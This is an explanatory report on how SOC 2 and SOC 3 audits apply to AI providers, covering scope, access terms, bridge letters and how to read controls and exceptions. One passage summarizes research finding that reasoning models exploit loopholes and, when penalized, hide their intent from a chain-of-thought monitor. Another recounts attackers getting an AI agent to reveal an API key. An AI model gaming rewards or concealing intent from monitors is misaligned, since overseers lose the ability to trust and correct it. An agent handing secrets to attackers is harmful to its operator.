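If Pennant, the invented chatbot company, switches from OpenAI's models to Claude, it can buy access from Anthropic or through any of the three cloud platforms. Its staff can also use Claude in office software or through personal accounts. Shoppers' questions may go to the same model however Pennant buys access, but which company operates the model, and therefore which report is relevant, can depend on that choice.

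| Route to Claude | Who operates the model | Where Pennant should look |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Anthropic | Anthropic's report |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS's report, for the service but probably not the model |
| Google Cloud | Google | Google's report, if its generative AI row includes models from other developers |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic's report, plus Microsoft's for any Azure infrastructure |
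| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Anthropic, as Microsoft's supplier | Microsoft's report for Copilot and Anthropic's for the model service |
| A personal Claude Pro account | Anthropic | No report that Anthropic lists for consumer plans |

The evidence for the Amazon and Google routes comes partly from a customer's question on a Microsoft forum. Sondre (2026), in *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*, wrote that Claude runs on the cloud provider's own infrastructure on both platforms. The post quotes Anthropic's documentation for one of its products, in which the company states, for those two routes only, that no conversation data is sent to Anthropic. On these routes, the safety of Pennant's data depends most on the cloud company's controls.

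Foundry is the route most likely to mislead a buyer. Microsoft promotes Claude there as "hosted on Azure", with the login, billing and data controls that customers already use. But Anthropic states in *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* that it operates the inference (running the model to produce answers) and is the data processor. Customers can instead choose a version hosted on Anthropic's own infrastructure. In both cases, Pennant would rely on Anthropic's staff and procedures, which Microsoft's auditor had no obvious reason to test.

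Data can leave Microsoft's environment even when the model is hosted on Azure. InfoQ (2026), citing Microsoft's documentation, reports that automatic safeguards can flag content for review by Anthropic's safety team. It also quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry. Pennant would need to ask Anthropic whether the system description in its SOC 2 report includes the Foundry service, and ask Microsoft which parts of the Azure hosting its own report covers.

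*Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reported that in September 2025, Microsoft's documentation excluded the use of Claude in Microsoft 365 Copilot from Microsoft's audit and compliance requirements and placed it under Anthropic's terms. In January 2026, Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor, a supplier that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf, and put Claude in Copilot under its own product terms and data protection agreement.

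The new contract makes Microsoft responsible to Pennant for its supplier, Anthropic, but does not put Anthropic's systems into Microsoft's SOC examination. Microsoft may carve Anthropic out as a subservice organization, as METR does with AWS. Pennant can check whether the report's section on suppliers names Anthropic. Microsoft also turns Claude off by default for customers in the EU and the UK and does not offer it in its government clouds.

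OpenAI's GPT models raise the same problem. Pennant can consult OpenAI's report if it uses the API and Microsoft's if it uses Azure OpenAI. OpenAI's matrix has no row for personal ChatGPT accounts. Microsoft 365 Copilot normally uses Azure OpenAI, but in June 2026 Microsoft added OpenAI as a subprocessor for some Copilot services. *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026) explains that OpenAI's own infrastructure can now handle some requests.

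A question that an employee types into Copilot may therefore fall under a different company's controls than it would have in May. An Azure report for the year to March 31, 2026 predates the change. Pennant should ask Microsoft which requests can go to OpenAI and whether a later report identifies OpenAI as a supplier.

### The main providers compared

In the table below, "not public" means that the provider leaves the detail out of its public scope lists, help articles and SOC 2 overviews. "Due" marks a period inferred from the provider's usual schedule. A recent date on a compliance page does not show which period a report covers. For example, StackPosture (2026), a tracker of suppliers' security credentials, confirmed Anthropic's SOC 2 Type II listing on June 10, 2026 by checking the company's help article. That date shows when the claim was online, but not which months the auditor examined.

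| Provider | AI services in scope | Categories | Latest SOC 2 period | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API Platform, Codex, and ChatGPT for businesses, education and healthcare | Security, availability, confidentiality, privacy | July 2025 to June 2026 | Not public |
| Anthropic | Commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Google Cloud and Workspace | Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Generative AI on Vertex AI, Gemini Enterprise, the Gemini app for Workspace and others | Not on the SOC 2 page; check the SOC 3 report | August 2025 to July 2026 (due September 2026) | Ernst & Young and Coalfire |
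| Microsoft, Azure report | Copilot Studio; very probably Azure OpenAI; check the appendices for Foundry | Security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality | October 2025 to September 2026 (due November 2026) | Not public |
| Microsoft, Office 365 report | Microsoft 365 Copilot not named; Type 2 coverage planned for 2026 | All five | October 2025 to September 2026 (due a few months after the period) | Not public |
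| AWS | Bedrock, almost certainly, without the models themselves | Security, availability, confidentiality, privacy | April 2025 to March 2026; next report due November 2026 | Ernst & Young |
| Cohere | API platform | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| xAI | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Mistral | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Meta | No SOC report mentioned for the Llama API | Not public | Not public | Not public |

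## Who may read the reports and how to get them

OpenAI's public matrix shows which products its SOC 2 report covers. To see the controls, tests and exceptions, a reader needs the report itself, which is restricted in two ways. The service auditor states in the report who should use it, and the provider requires readers to accept contractual confidentiality terms that limit what they may do with it. A reader can meet one restriction and still violate the other, though people often treat both as a single rule that SOC 2 reports are confidential.

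### The auditor's restriction on use

The auditor's letter ends with a paragraph headed "Restricted Use". The audit firm Sensiba, in *Why You Can't Freely Share Your SOC 2 Report*, describes the wording as standard in every SOC 2 report. The version in METR's report lists these readers:

- METR's own management
- "user entities", meaning customers of the examined system on the date of the examination
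- business partners who face risks from dealing with the system
- practitioners, such as accountants, who provide services to those customers and partners
- prospective customers and business partners
- regulators

The customers who may read a Type 2 report, called user entities, are those who used the system during some or all of the period the report covers. Journalists, academics and members of the public are not listed as permitted readers. Someone who pays for a personal ChatGPT account is a customer of OpenAI, but would count as a user entity only if the examined system included personal accounts.

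The paragraph also requires "sufficient knowledge and understanding" of seven matters, including the service, the trust services criteria, the limits of internal control and how a supplier's controls work with the provider's. Read literally, this condition could apply only to regulators, the last group listed, but Sensiba applies it to readers in general.

Access is limited because an untrained reader can easily draw the wrong conclusion. A person who doesn't know about carve-outs might think METR's auditor had inspected Amazon's data centres. Another might see one exception, such as the account that Pennant closed eleven days late, and conclude that someone had stolen data.

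The paragraph identifies the readers for whom the auditor wrote the report. It is not a confidentiality agreement, and readers sign nothing. METR has posted its whole report online, including the paragraph. A journalist who reads that copy breaks no agreement, but the auditor has warned that the report is not for them.

### The confidentiality terms for OpenAI's report

The duty to keep a report confidential comes from the provider's contract. Salesforce's compliance site, which carries OpenAI's report for the first half of 2025, publishes its terms. A person who opens the report accepts them both personally and on behalf of their employer. Anyone without authority to bind their employer may not open it.

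Under the terms, readers may use the report only to evaluate OpenAI's services for use by their company or its affiliates. The company must protect the report as carefully as it protects its own confidential information, and with at least reasonable care. OpenAI can enforce the terms as if it had signed them.

These rules are narrower than the auditor's list, so some of the people the auditor had in mind can't simply be handed a copy.

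| Reader | On the auditor's standard list? | Under the terms on Salesforce's site |
|---|---|---|
| An employee assessing OpenAI | Yes | Allowed if the employee needs the report for that purpose and has signed a suitable confidentiality agreement |
| The company's outside accountant | Yes | Needs OpenAI's written consent |
| A regulator | Yes, with enough knowledge | Needs OpenAI's written consent, unless the law compels disclosure |
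| The company's own customers | Not clearly | Need OpenAI's written consent |
| A journalist | No | Needs OpenAI's written consent |

If the law compels a company to hand over the report, the company must tell OpenAI first where it legally can, and must help OpenAI contest the demand at OpenAI's expense. An informal request from a regulator would not count as legal compulsion.

The terms do not cover information that is already public, or that the reader already knew, received lawfully from someone else or worked out independently. If Pennant, the invented chatbot company, had read the report on these terms, it could tell a shop which products and months the report covers, because OpenAI publishes those facts, but it could not tell the shop about an exception in the report.

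Salesforce uses almost the same wording for its "Azure OpenAI" report, with Microsoft's name in place of OpenAI's. The wording may therefore be Salesforce's template. A customer who gets the report directly from OpenAI should read the terms there, which may differ.

### Where each provider keeps its reports

| Provider | Where to find the SOC 2 report | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trust Portal | A portal account |
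| Anthropic | Trust portal | A request, subject to confidentiality |
| Google | Compliance Reports Manager | A request as a customer |
| Microsoft | Service Trust Portal | An organization's account, paid or trial, and acceptance of a non-disclosure agreement |
| Amazon | AWS Artifact | An AWS account and acceptance of a non-disclosure agreement |

**OpenAI.** Customers with an active account can find the report in the portal under "Compliance" and then "SOC 2 Type 2", according to the notice for the report that runs to June 2026. OpenAI commits to less in its standard contract. In the data processing addendum that took effect on January 1, 2026, it agrees to supply its policies and, where data protection law requires it, to let the customer audit it once a year at the customer's expense. Where the law permits, OpenAI may instead provide a summary of its audit reports. A customer that needs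 the full report every year, for instance to satisfy a bank regulator, should ask for a clause that requires OpenAI to provide it.

**Anthropic** sends commercial customers to its portal to request copies. *How we approach security*, the documentation for its programming assistant, confirms that the portal includes a SOC 2 Type 2 report. Under its addendum, Anthropic provides the report when a customer asks in writing. Customers may also audit Anthropic's controls at their own expense, normally no more than once in twelve months. They may use the results only to meet regulatory audit requirements or to confirm that Anthropic is keeping to the addendum.

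**Google** provides its core reports through Compliance Reports Manager, an online tool. For the few products with separate reports, Google Cloud tells customers to contact sales or support. Even intended readers can have trouble getting a report. In *SOC 2 Type 2 Report*, a thread on a Google forum, someone at the University of California, Davis, asks other users for the report on Looker, Google's data-analysis product, because nobody on the team assessing Looker could get into Compliance Reports Manager. One user who replied had obtained the report through a Google account manager.

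**Microsoft.** Downloading SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports for Office 365 requires a subscription or free trial, which Microsoft attributes to AICPA requirements. Accepting trial accounts is consistent with the auditor's list of permitted readers, which includes prospective customers. Microsoft restricts some documents to people with particular roles in their organization, such as compliance administrator or security reader. It keeps documents available for at least twelve months or until a new version appears, so a company that may have to justify an old decision should save the report it relied on.

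**Amazon.** Every AWS account includes access to AWS Artifact, and opening an account is free. A reader who already has a non-disclosure agreement with Amazon covering the same information can rely on it. Other readers must accept a non-disclosure agreement each time they open a confidential report, according to AWS's *How can I sign or share a compliance report*.

Amazon's rules on sharing are harder to follow because they have changed. In December 2020, AWS (2020) dropped the click-through agreement for most compliance reports and put terms on each report's first page instead, some of which let customers pass the report to their own customers. But AWS still requires a non-disclosure agreement for SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports. Under its user guide, customers may share documents marked confidential with people in their company, their regulators and their auditors, but not with their own customers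 or on a website. Whether a particular report may be shared depends on the terms on its first page. If Pennant runs on AWS and a shop wants to see AWS's report, the shop can most simply open a free account and download its own copy.

That copy will be traceable. AWS puts a unique watermark on every download and asks customers not to email reports or post them online.

### SOC 3 reports

A SOC 3 report suits people who cannot or do not want to accept such terms. Sensiba describes it as an optional addition to a SOC 2 report and says it leaves out the detailed list of controls and other sensitive information. The AICPA therefore lets anyone read and share it.

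A public SOC 3 report can include facts missing from a provider's marketing pages, such as AWS's statement about the foundation models in Amazon Bedrock.

How openly providers publish these reports varies:

- **Amazon** puts its latest SOC 3 report on its website.
- **Microsoft** makes the Azure report public, according to Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 3*. Office 365 has a separate SOC 3 report.
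- **Google** calls its report public and bases it on the same scope as the related SOC 2 report, but Google Cloud's *SOC 3* sends customers to Compliance Reports Manager to request it. Packt's *Compliance in the cloud*, part of an exam guide, explains that anyone can download some of Google's compliance reports, while others go through an account manager. An outsider should try the tool before assuming that the SOC 3 report is closed to them.
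- **OpenAI** may have a public report too. StackPosture's *OpenAI* (2026), an entry in the third-party tracker, lists a SOC 3 report that anyone could download from OpenAI's portal in June 2026. OpenAI's notices and security page mention only SOC 2, so a reader would have to look in the portal to confirm it.
- **Anthropic** lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II among its credentials, but no SOC 3 report.

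A SOC 3 report is the best place for a researcher or journalist to start. It can show who the auditor was, which period and categories the audit covered, and what opinion the auditor gave. For a buyer with access to the SOC 2 report, that report is the better choice because it includes the test results.

### Bridge letters

Bridge letters cover some of the time since a report's period ended, but no auditor tests them. In their letters, Google Cloud summarizes material changes or issues in its controls, and Microsoft vouches for its own performance over the previous three months.

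The schedules differ:

| Provider | When letters appear | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Monthly, with quarter-end letters ready to download | The time since the last SOC report's period ended |
| Microsoft, Azure | First week of each quarter | The previous three months |
| Microsoft, Office 365 | End of each quarter | The previous three months |
| Amazon | First week of each month, as a rule | The time from the last SOC report to the letter |

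A customer assessing Google in early December 2026 would probably have a SOC 2 report that runs through July 31 and a downloadable letter that runs through September 30. The customer would have to contact sales or support for a letter that covers October and November.

An Azure letter may soon become redundant. The October letter covers July to September, and the auditor's report on those months follows in mid-November. The customer should then replace the letter with the report, because an auditor has tested the controls that Microsoft had only vouched for.

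Bridge letters are most useful after a known change. For example, Microsoft made OpenAI a supplier for some Microsoft 365 Copilot services in June 2026. A customer could check whether this change appears in the Office 365 letter for that quarter and, if not, ask Microsoft why. Neither Google nor Amazon treats the letters as public. Google does not issue letters for SOC 3 reports and refers readers to its SOC 2 letters.

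### Amazon's machine-readable reports

In June 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released its spring SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports as data files as well as PDFs. Fischer (2026), in *Spring 2026 SOC 1 and 2 reports are now available in OSCAL*, announced that AWS was the first major cloud provider to do this. The data files use the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's format for security information. OSCAL gives each piece of information a fixed place in the file, so software can find it without interpreting a PDF.

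A bank that keeps a register of its suppliers' controls could load AWS's controls into it automatically. If AWS releases later reports in the same form, software could also pick out the controls that changed from one report to the next, though someone would still have to judge whether the changes matter.

The new format does not let more people read the reports. Customers download the files from AWS Artifact, where AWS requires a non-disclosure agreement for SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports. The release does not include the public SOC 3 report. Uploading a confidential report to another company's AI service could count as sharing it with an outsider, so customers should check the report's terms first.

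### What else is in a trust portal

A provider's trust portal may hold several kinds of evidence, and a reader has to check who vouches for each item. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, which links to the portal, lists a SOC 2 examination, ISO certificates and a self-assessment under one heading, "Our accreditations". The portal's list of updates adds a research publication.

| Item | Who stands behind it |
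|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | An independent auditor, who signs an opinion |
| ISO 27001 and 27701 certificates | A certification body, which checks how OpenAI manages security and privacy against a standard |
| Compliance with the payment card standard, for parts of ChatGPT | OpenAI in the public notice, which offers customers the supporting documents |
| Entry in the STAR registry | OpenAI, which answered a questionnaire that the Cloud Security Alliance lists as a self-assessment |
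| "Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models" | OpenAI, as its own research |

In its research publication on model behaviour, OpenAI reports that its reasoning models exploit loopholes when they can, and that a second model can catch them by reading their chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Penalizing a model for "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intent.

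OpenAI labels this notice "General" and the notices about SOC 2, ISO and payment cards "Compliance", so it does not present the research as something an auditor has examined. Someone hurrying through a supplier questionnaire could still miss the label, see a safety paper and a SOC 2 report on the same portal, and record that an auditor had checked OpenAI's method for catching misbehaving models, though nothing in the notice supports that.

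Providers' portals often mix auditors' reports with documents the companies wrote themselves. Microsoft's portal offers both audit reports and its own white papers, and has an "AI Resources" category for material on Copilot and Azure OpenAI. OpenAI says US government agencies can also use its portal to review evidence for the federal FedRAMP program. A reader should note who wrote each document, whether anyone independent signed it, and what that person examined.

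### The case for and against secrecy

Sensiba's main argument for restricting access is that a SOC 2 report contains a detailed system description and a list of controls, which competitors and attackers could exploit. For example, the report of METR, a nonprofit with about 30 staff, names the products it uses for sign-in, password storage and device management. An attacker could use these names to write a convincing fake security alert. An AI developer has far more to protect than METR, and its report may contain much more detail.

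The argument is sound, but these reports are easy to get. Anyone can open an AWS account for free, and Microsoft accepts trial accounts. A non-disclosure agreement won't deter a criminal who is willing to break into a cloud provider. The contracts probably do more to stop honest customers from circulating reports, and watermarks discourage leaks by making them traceable. These measures have some value because they keep the details off search engines.

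Readers may also misread the reports, and portals do little to prevent this. The sign-in conditions that Microsoft and Amazon publish require an account and an agreement, but not evidence that the reader understands internal control. A junior employee with no training can download a report if the employer's account allows it, but an academic who specializes in auditing cannot properly use it for research. Publishing a report with a plain explanation of its limits might prevent more mistakes than requiring readers to sign in.

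Providers use SOC 2 in public to win trust, but because the reports are confidential, much of the public can't check their claims. For example, someone with a free ChatGPT account can read OpenAI's broad statement about SOC 2 coverage but probably isn't one of the report's intended readers. A journalist could open an account to get a report, but under terms like those on Salesforce's site, reading it for an article would breach the purpose clause.

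Restricted access also makes poor audits harder to detect. The auditor Terry O'Brien has complained about reports that were identical except for the client's logo. Only someone who had seen several reports could notice this, and most customers see one supplier's report at a time and have promised not to show it to others. The accounting firm KPMG now urges business leaders to look beyond the compliance certificate and ask how confident they are in the quality and accuracy of their SOC 2 reports. Outside researchers could help answer that question if they were free to compare reports.

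Providers could tell the public more without publishing their full reports. One option is a SOC for Cybersecurity report, in which accountants report on a company's cybersecurity program to general readers, according to a comparison of report types on the US Department of Labor's website (2022). Providers could also publish the products, categories and period that each SOC 2 report covers, as OpenAI does. These facts would be of little help to an attacker. If Anthropic published them, buyers would no longer have to choose between consultants' conflicting lists of the categories in its report.

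A SOC 3 report would provide the same facts with an auditor's signature, but it would not list the exceptions. Customers who have read about the exceptions in the full report have usually agreed to keep them confidential.

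## What the text of a report says about an AI system

Two public documents show how an accountant's report deals with an AI system: OpenAI's SOC 3 report on its API in late 2022, and METR's SOC 2 report on the platform where the nonprofit tests AI models. METR's report is complete, and a reader can trace a commitment METR lists to the criteria and controls behind it. But METR doesn't sell models, so its report doesn't show what Anthropic or Google would disclose.

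### OpenAI's SOC 3 report on its API

OpenAI's report covers October to December 2022, so it is now useful mainly as history. The auditor signed it in April 2023, after OpenAI had launched GPT-4 in March. A customer who used the report that spring to approve GPT-4 would have been relying on evidence from before the model's release.

The report covers only one category, security, so the auditor gave no opinion on whether the API stayed available or whether OpenAI handled personal information properly. The examinations have grown since then. According to notices on OpenAI's portal, the latest SOC 2 report covers four categories over twelve months.

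The 2022 report excludes the controls of Microsoft Azure, the cloud platform that hosted the API. A customer who wanted evidence about the data centres needed Microsoft's report as well.

The report also leaves some duties to customers. With any API, one obvious duty is to guard the key, the secret code that identifies the customer's software to the provider. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used for publicly available models, and over three weeks they used up credits worth about $600,000 (METR, 2026). The developer had given METR the credits, and METR had no way at the time to set a spending limit on the key.

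This could have happened even if all of the developer's own controls had worked. A clean opinion on a model provider therefore gives little assurance to a customer that leaves its key exposed.

### What METR's report covers

METR's auditor examined the "Production Inspect Action Platform" as of August 1, 2025. METR uses the platform to run evaluations automatically, meaning that software gives a model tasks and records how it does. The description puts these parts in scope:

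- the connections through which staff submit evaluations and collect results
- the machines that run the evaluations in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments
- the stores of logs and results, and a web viewer for reading them
- Middleman, a service that passes requests to the models
- the supporting systems for releasing software, storing passwords and keys, and raising alerts

METR excludes developers' sandboxes, accounts outside the live system and hosting by Amazon Web Services (AWS). It also excludes anything that supports the platform only "indirectly", but doesn't list what that covers. A partner concerned about a particular system would have to ask METR whether it is excluded.

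The boundary of an examination can leave out systems that attackers exploit. The key that attackers stole in March 2026 was on a server that a METR researcher had set up personally. A flaw in an app the researcher had built with AI help silently switched off the login check, and the attackers then asked an AI agent on the server to reveal the key. An auditor examining only METR's production platform would have had little reason to include that server.

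The report's description mentions AI models mostly as things that METR tests and keeps secret. METR's most sensitive class of data includes the performance, identity or even existence of unreleased models. METR says it has protected such data with measures such as code names, limits on sharing information within teams, short retention periods and encryption on the user's side. Staff get access to different "model tiers" depending on their role.

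These passages are the most relevant in the report for an AI developer deciding whether to lend METR an unreleased model, but METR presents the methods as examples and doesn't promise them to every partner. None of the controls that METR later maps to the criteria requires code names or limits on sharing within teams, so a developer that needs either should put it in the contract.

The auditor gave no opinion on whether METR's capability assessments are any good. METR chose only the security category, and none of that category's criteria covers whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. METR does write that the platform delivers "comprehensive model capability assessments", but that sentence describes the platform's purpose.

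Suppose a programming error made METR's software mark correct answers as wrong. METR requires staff to test and review software changes before release, so a colleague might catch the error. The auditor considered whether that rule was suitable for protecting the system. If the colleague missed the error, METR could publish a misleading result even if its platform was secure.

### From commitments to controls

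METR lists six security commitments, which it describes as established internally:

- Restrict access to people who need it for their role.
- Use intrusion detection to find attacks from outside.
- Scan regularly for vulnerabilities and run penetration tests on the live system.
- Have procedures for managing incidents and notifying those affected.
- Encrypt customer data in storage and in transit.
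- Use "data retention and data disposal".

Most of these are loose. METR could meet the last one, for example, by keeping data for a week or for ten years. The controls in the fourth part of the report show more of what METR does. The table below lists four of them with the criteria they address. The last column illustrates how an auditor might test each control in a Type 2 examination, as METR's Type 1 report contains no tests.

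| Criterion | METR's control | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| CC6.2: give access only to authorized users and remove it when they no longer need it | Review everyone's access each quarter | Read the records of two reviews and check that staff removed the access that reviewers rejected |
| CC7.2: watch the system for signs of attack, disaster or error | Use an intrusion detection system to monitor the network continuously | Inspect the settings and follow several alerts to see who responded |
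| CC7.4: respond to security incidents under a defined program | Test the incident response plan at least once a year | Read the record of the latest exercise and check its date |
| CC8.1: authorize, test and approve changes | Test, review and approve each change before it goes live | Pick 25 changes and look for approval by someone other than the author |

METR lists no control of its own for CC6.4, the criterion on physical access, and refers to AWS, so the evidence is in AWS's report.

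The system description often gives numbers that the controls leave out, so it helps to read the two together. One control requires METR to patch its infrastructure "as a part of routine maintenance" but sets no deadline. The description gives a limit of three days for critical security patches and seven for others, which someone comparing METR with another supplier would want to know.

Readers can also check whether each commitment has a matching control. METR commits to both encryption and penetration tests, but its list of controls includes one for encrypting stored data, under criterion CC6.1, and none for penetration tests. The auditor's opinion can still be right, because the auditor judges the controls together and METR lists other ways of finding weaknesses, including continuous scans. But a partner who cares about penetration tests should ask METR for the date and results of the latest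 one.

The number of controls can be misleading too. METR's list has roughly 140 entries but only about 65 different controls, because many controls are listed under more than one criterion. The vulnerability scan appears under eight, so if an auditor later found that the scans had stopped for two months, that one failure would affect all eight.

### What happened after the date examined

METR included two short notes covering August 1 to December 16, 2025, the date the auditor signed. In them, METR reported that it had moved its main work from an older platform, Vivaria, to Inspect Action, and that no significant incidents had affected the services.

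The thefts of credits began the following March. In May 2026, while attackers were already probing its public systems, METR also accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public viewer for evaluation transcripts, and a bug made unpublished data reachable. The database was supposed to hold data only from non-sensitive models, but it mistakenly contained some sensitive model data too. An outside security researcher found the bug and reported it. According to METR, the attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but there is no sign that they found the bug or reached any private data.

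The auditor's opinion concerned the design of controls on one day, seven months before the first incident, so neither incident proves the auditor wrong. But the incidents show how little a partner can learn from a Type 1 report about the following year.

METR says it has since separated its public applications from its internal systems, added spending alerts to keys where possible and introduced a security review for researchers who put applications online. Partners who consider those measures important can check whether they appear among the controls in METR's next report and whether an auditor has tested them.

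### Tests and exceptions

OpenAI's 2022 report and METR's report have opposite gaps, and a Type 2 SOC 2 report fills both.

| | OpenAI's SOC 3 (2022) | METR's SOC 2 Type 1 (2025) | A SOC 2 Type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time covered | Three months | One day | A period, often twelve months |
| Detailed list of controls | No | Yes | Yes |
| Opinion on whether controls worked | Yes | No | Yes |
| Auditor's tests and results | No | No | Yes |
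| Exceptions | No | No | Yes, if the auditor found any |

The tests take up a lot of space. METR's controls fill about 20 pages. The Type 2 report on the website of ANS (2025), a British technology company, has more than 120 pages of security controls and tests, followed by management's response to exceptions.

ContractPod Technologies' *Type 2 SOC 2 2024* (2025), on the company's AI-based product, may be the closest public example of a SOC report on a commercial AI service. It covers security, availability and confidentiality over the twelve months to September 30, 2024. The company posted it on its own website, although the report's pages are marked "Proprietary and Confidential".

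A typical report lists each control with the auditor's test and its result. The verb describing the test shows how strong the evidence is. "Inquired" means the auditor asked someone, "observed" means the auditor watched the control in use, "inspected" means the auditor looked at a record or setting, and "reperformed" means the auditor carried out the control again and compared the outcome.

Auditors often combine these methods, and inquiry is a reasonable way to start. Alone, it is weak evidence because the person answering may be mistaken or want the company to pass. A February 2026 article in the Journal of Accountancy warns that a rushed or overly automated SOC examination may rely on the client's word where the auditor should have done more.

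"No exceptions noted" means that the auditor found no failures in the items tested. A random sample of 25 items is likely to reveal widespread failure but can easily miss rare failure. Suppose that engineers skipped approval for 5 percent of a large number of software changes. An auditor who picked 25 changes at random would have about a 28 percent chance of finding no failures (0.95^25 ≈ 0.28). If engineers had skipped approval for 10 percent, the chance would fall to about 7 percent.

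A control may also go untested because the event that triggers it never occurred during the period. If a company had no security incidents, its auditor could read the procedure for handling them but could not test whether staff followed it. Careful readers look for a note that the event did not occur.

**Reading an exception.** Suppose the auditor of Pennant, the invented chatbot company, finds that managers skipped one of the year's four access reviews. Pennant responds that the manager in charge was on leave and that two people now share the task. A shop whose customers' conversations are on Pennant's system might ask:

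- Did anyone keep access that the missing review would have removed, and did they use it?
- Did another control, such as automatic closure of leavers' accounts, limit the damage?
- Did the auditor find the same failure last year?
- Has anyone outside Pennant checked that the new arrangement works?

Answering the third question requires last year's report, so old copies are worth keeping. The fourth question is easy to forget because management's response, which the auditor has not examined, often follows the auditor's findings and can look like part of them.

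The number of exceptions is a poor measure of risk. Three late training sessions would probably matter less to a shop than one unapproved change to the software that stores its customers' conversations. A report with a few well-explained exceptions may also be better evidence of a serious examination than one with none. Sean Linton, chair of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, told the Journal of Accountancy that companies that care about security see findings as a chance to improve.

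SOC reports can cover periods of different lengths, even when they come from the same company. The 2026 report described earlier, from the materials-software company QuesTek, covers twelve months, while QuesTek Innovations (2025) covers only November 27, 2023 to February 26, 2024. An auditor would normally see only one quarterly access review in three months but could compare four in twelve. A short period is reasonable for a company's first Type 2 report because it gives customers some evidence sooner. If an established provider's report covers a short period, a buyer should ask why and whether another report covers the months before it.

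### Who signed the report

METR's auditor is Insight Assurance LLC of Tampa, Florida. US state law requires a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) to perform these examinations, as Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA explained in the Journal of Accountancy podcast. A reader can look up the firm's licence with the state's accountancy board.

Readers can also check a firm's peer review, in which outside accountants examine a sample of its work. If the firm performs SOC 1 or SOC 2 examinations, the reviewer must include some of that work in the sample, according to the AICPA. Firms that do not cooperate can lose their place in the program, according to the AICPA's questions and answers about peer review (2026).

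The AICPA has a database that shows a firm's peer review status and the date of its latest review. The accounting firm Plante Moran recommends using it in *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026). Plante Moran also considers it reasonable to ask an auditor for its peer review report and about any ties to companies that sell compliance software.

A good peer review is evidence about the firm rather than a particular report, because the reviewer samples past work and may never have opened the file on the provider in question. A firm's size and reputation are also unreliable guides to the quality of its work for any one client. The signature is most useful for ruling out the worst cases, such as an unlicensed signer or a firm that has never had a peer review.

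Only a reader with access to OpenAI's current SOC 2 report can make these checks for it, using the name at the end of the auditor's letter.

### The AICPA's concern about hurried examinations

The checks matter more in 2026 because some vendors promise SOC 2 reports within weeks or hours. Their software can collect evidence directly from a company's systems, which saves staff from sending dozens of screenshots. Pawlicki supports such tools, and the AICPA's *FAQs* (2026) on their use in SOC 2 examinations also describe them as a way to improve efficiency. METR lists a compliance platform, Vanta, among its software, and that is no reason to doubt its report.

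Pawlicki's main concern is about vendors that allegedly promise clean opinions and draft standard reports, which an accountant signs without doing the examination. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve, a compliance-software company, has faced allegations over its SOC 2 work and disputes parts of them. The commentary suggests that such practices are probably not the norm but says there is no way to tell how widespread they are.

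A vendor can also put pressure on an honest auditor. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) gives examples of contract terms that could threaten an auditor's independence or the quality of the work:

- The vendor sets the deadline without regard to how much evidence the auditor needs.
- The vendor sells the examination as part of a package and decides the auditor's fee.
- The auditor depends on one vendor for most new clients.
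- The auditor has to pay the vendor for access to evidence.

A customer reading the report can't see these contracts, but some warning signs are public. According to the article, the profession's ethics code may prohibit advertising guarantees such as a "clean audit" or a "100% pass rate". A buyer who finds such a guarantee on the website of a supplier's compliance vendor has good reason to ask who chose the auditor and who set the fee.

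In May 2026, the AICPA told peer reviewers how to look for hurried work. Its *Reviewer Alert* (2026) lists the hours that firms spend on SOC 2 examinations as a risk factor, and the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains the approach. Reading one SOC 2 file often doesn't reveal copied work.

The reviewer starts by asking how the firm uses outside software, whether its timelines are reasonable and whether it adapts its work to each client. If the answers suggest higher risk, the reviewer may select several examinations, often about five, from different partners at the firm. The reviewer then compares them with one another and with earlier years' reports, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

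If the firm did not follow professional standards in all material respects, the reviewer labels the work "nonconforming". This makes it more likely that the firm's peer review report will record a deficiency and that the firm will have to take follow-up action, such as changing its quality controls or having an outsider review completed examinations. The AICPA planned to begin contacting the people leading relevant peer reviews on June 1, 2026. In some cases, a specialist checks the peer reviewer's conclusions.

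Peer review is a sensible response to copied reports because it gives someone the chance to compare them, but it is slow to help a particular buyer. A report signed in early 2026 could remain in use for a year before anyone reviews the firm that signed it, and the reviewer might choose other clients' files. An unlicensed signer, or a firm outside the peer review program, would not be reviewed at all.

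Buyers can make part of the comparison themselves. Linton suggests asking whether a report is tailored to the system, whether the controls reflect the risks of the industry and whether the tests suit the controls. The description in METR's report is clearly specific to METR, since it mentions Middleman and unreleased models. Most of the controls would fit almost any software company, and some even set rules about "customers" for a platform that only METR operates. Standard wording is common for standard controls such as background checks, so this is not evidence of poor work by the auditor. A Type 1 report has no tests of operation, so buyers need a Type 2 report to answer Linton's last question.

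KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) similarly tells readers to judge a report by its scope, the rigour of its testing and its findings, though the accounting firm has an interest in selling careful examinations. A buyer of AI services who has little time can start with the test results for controls on access to customers' data. If the auditor only asked staff whether those controls worked, the buyer should ask the provider for better evidence before sending it anything sensitive.

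## Why model behaviour, alignment and dangerous capabilities fall outside the reports

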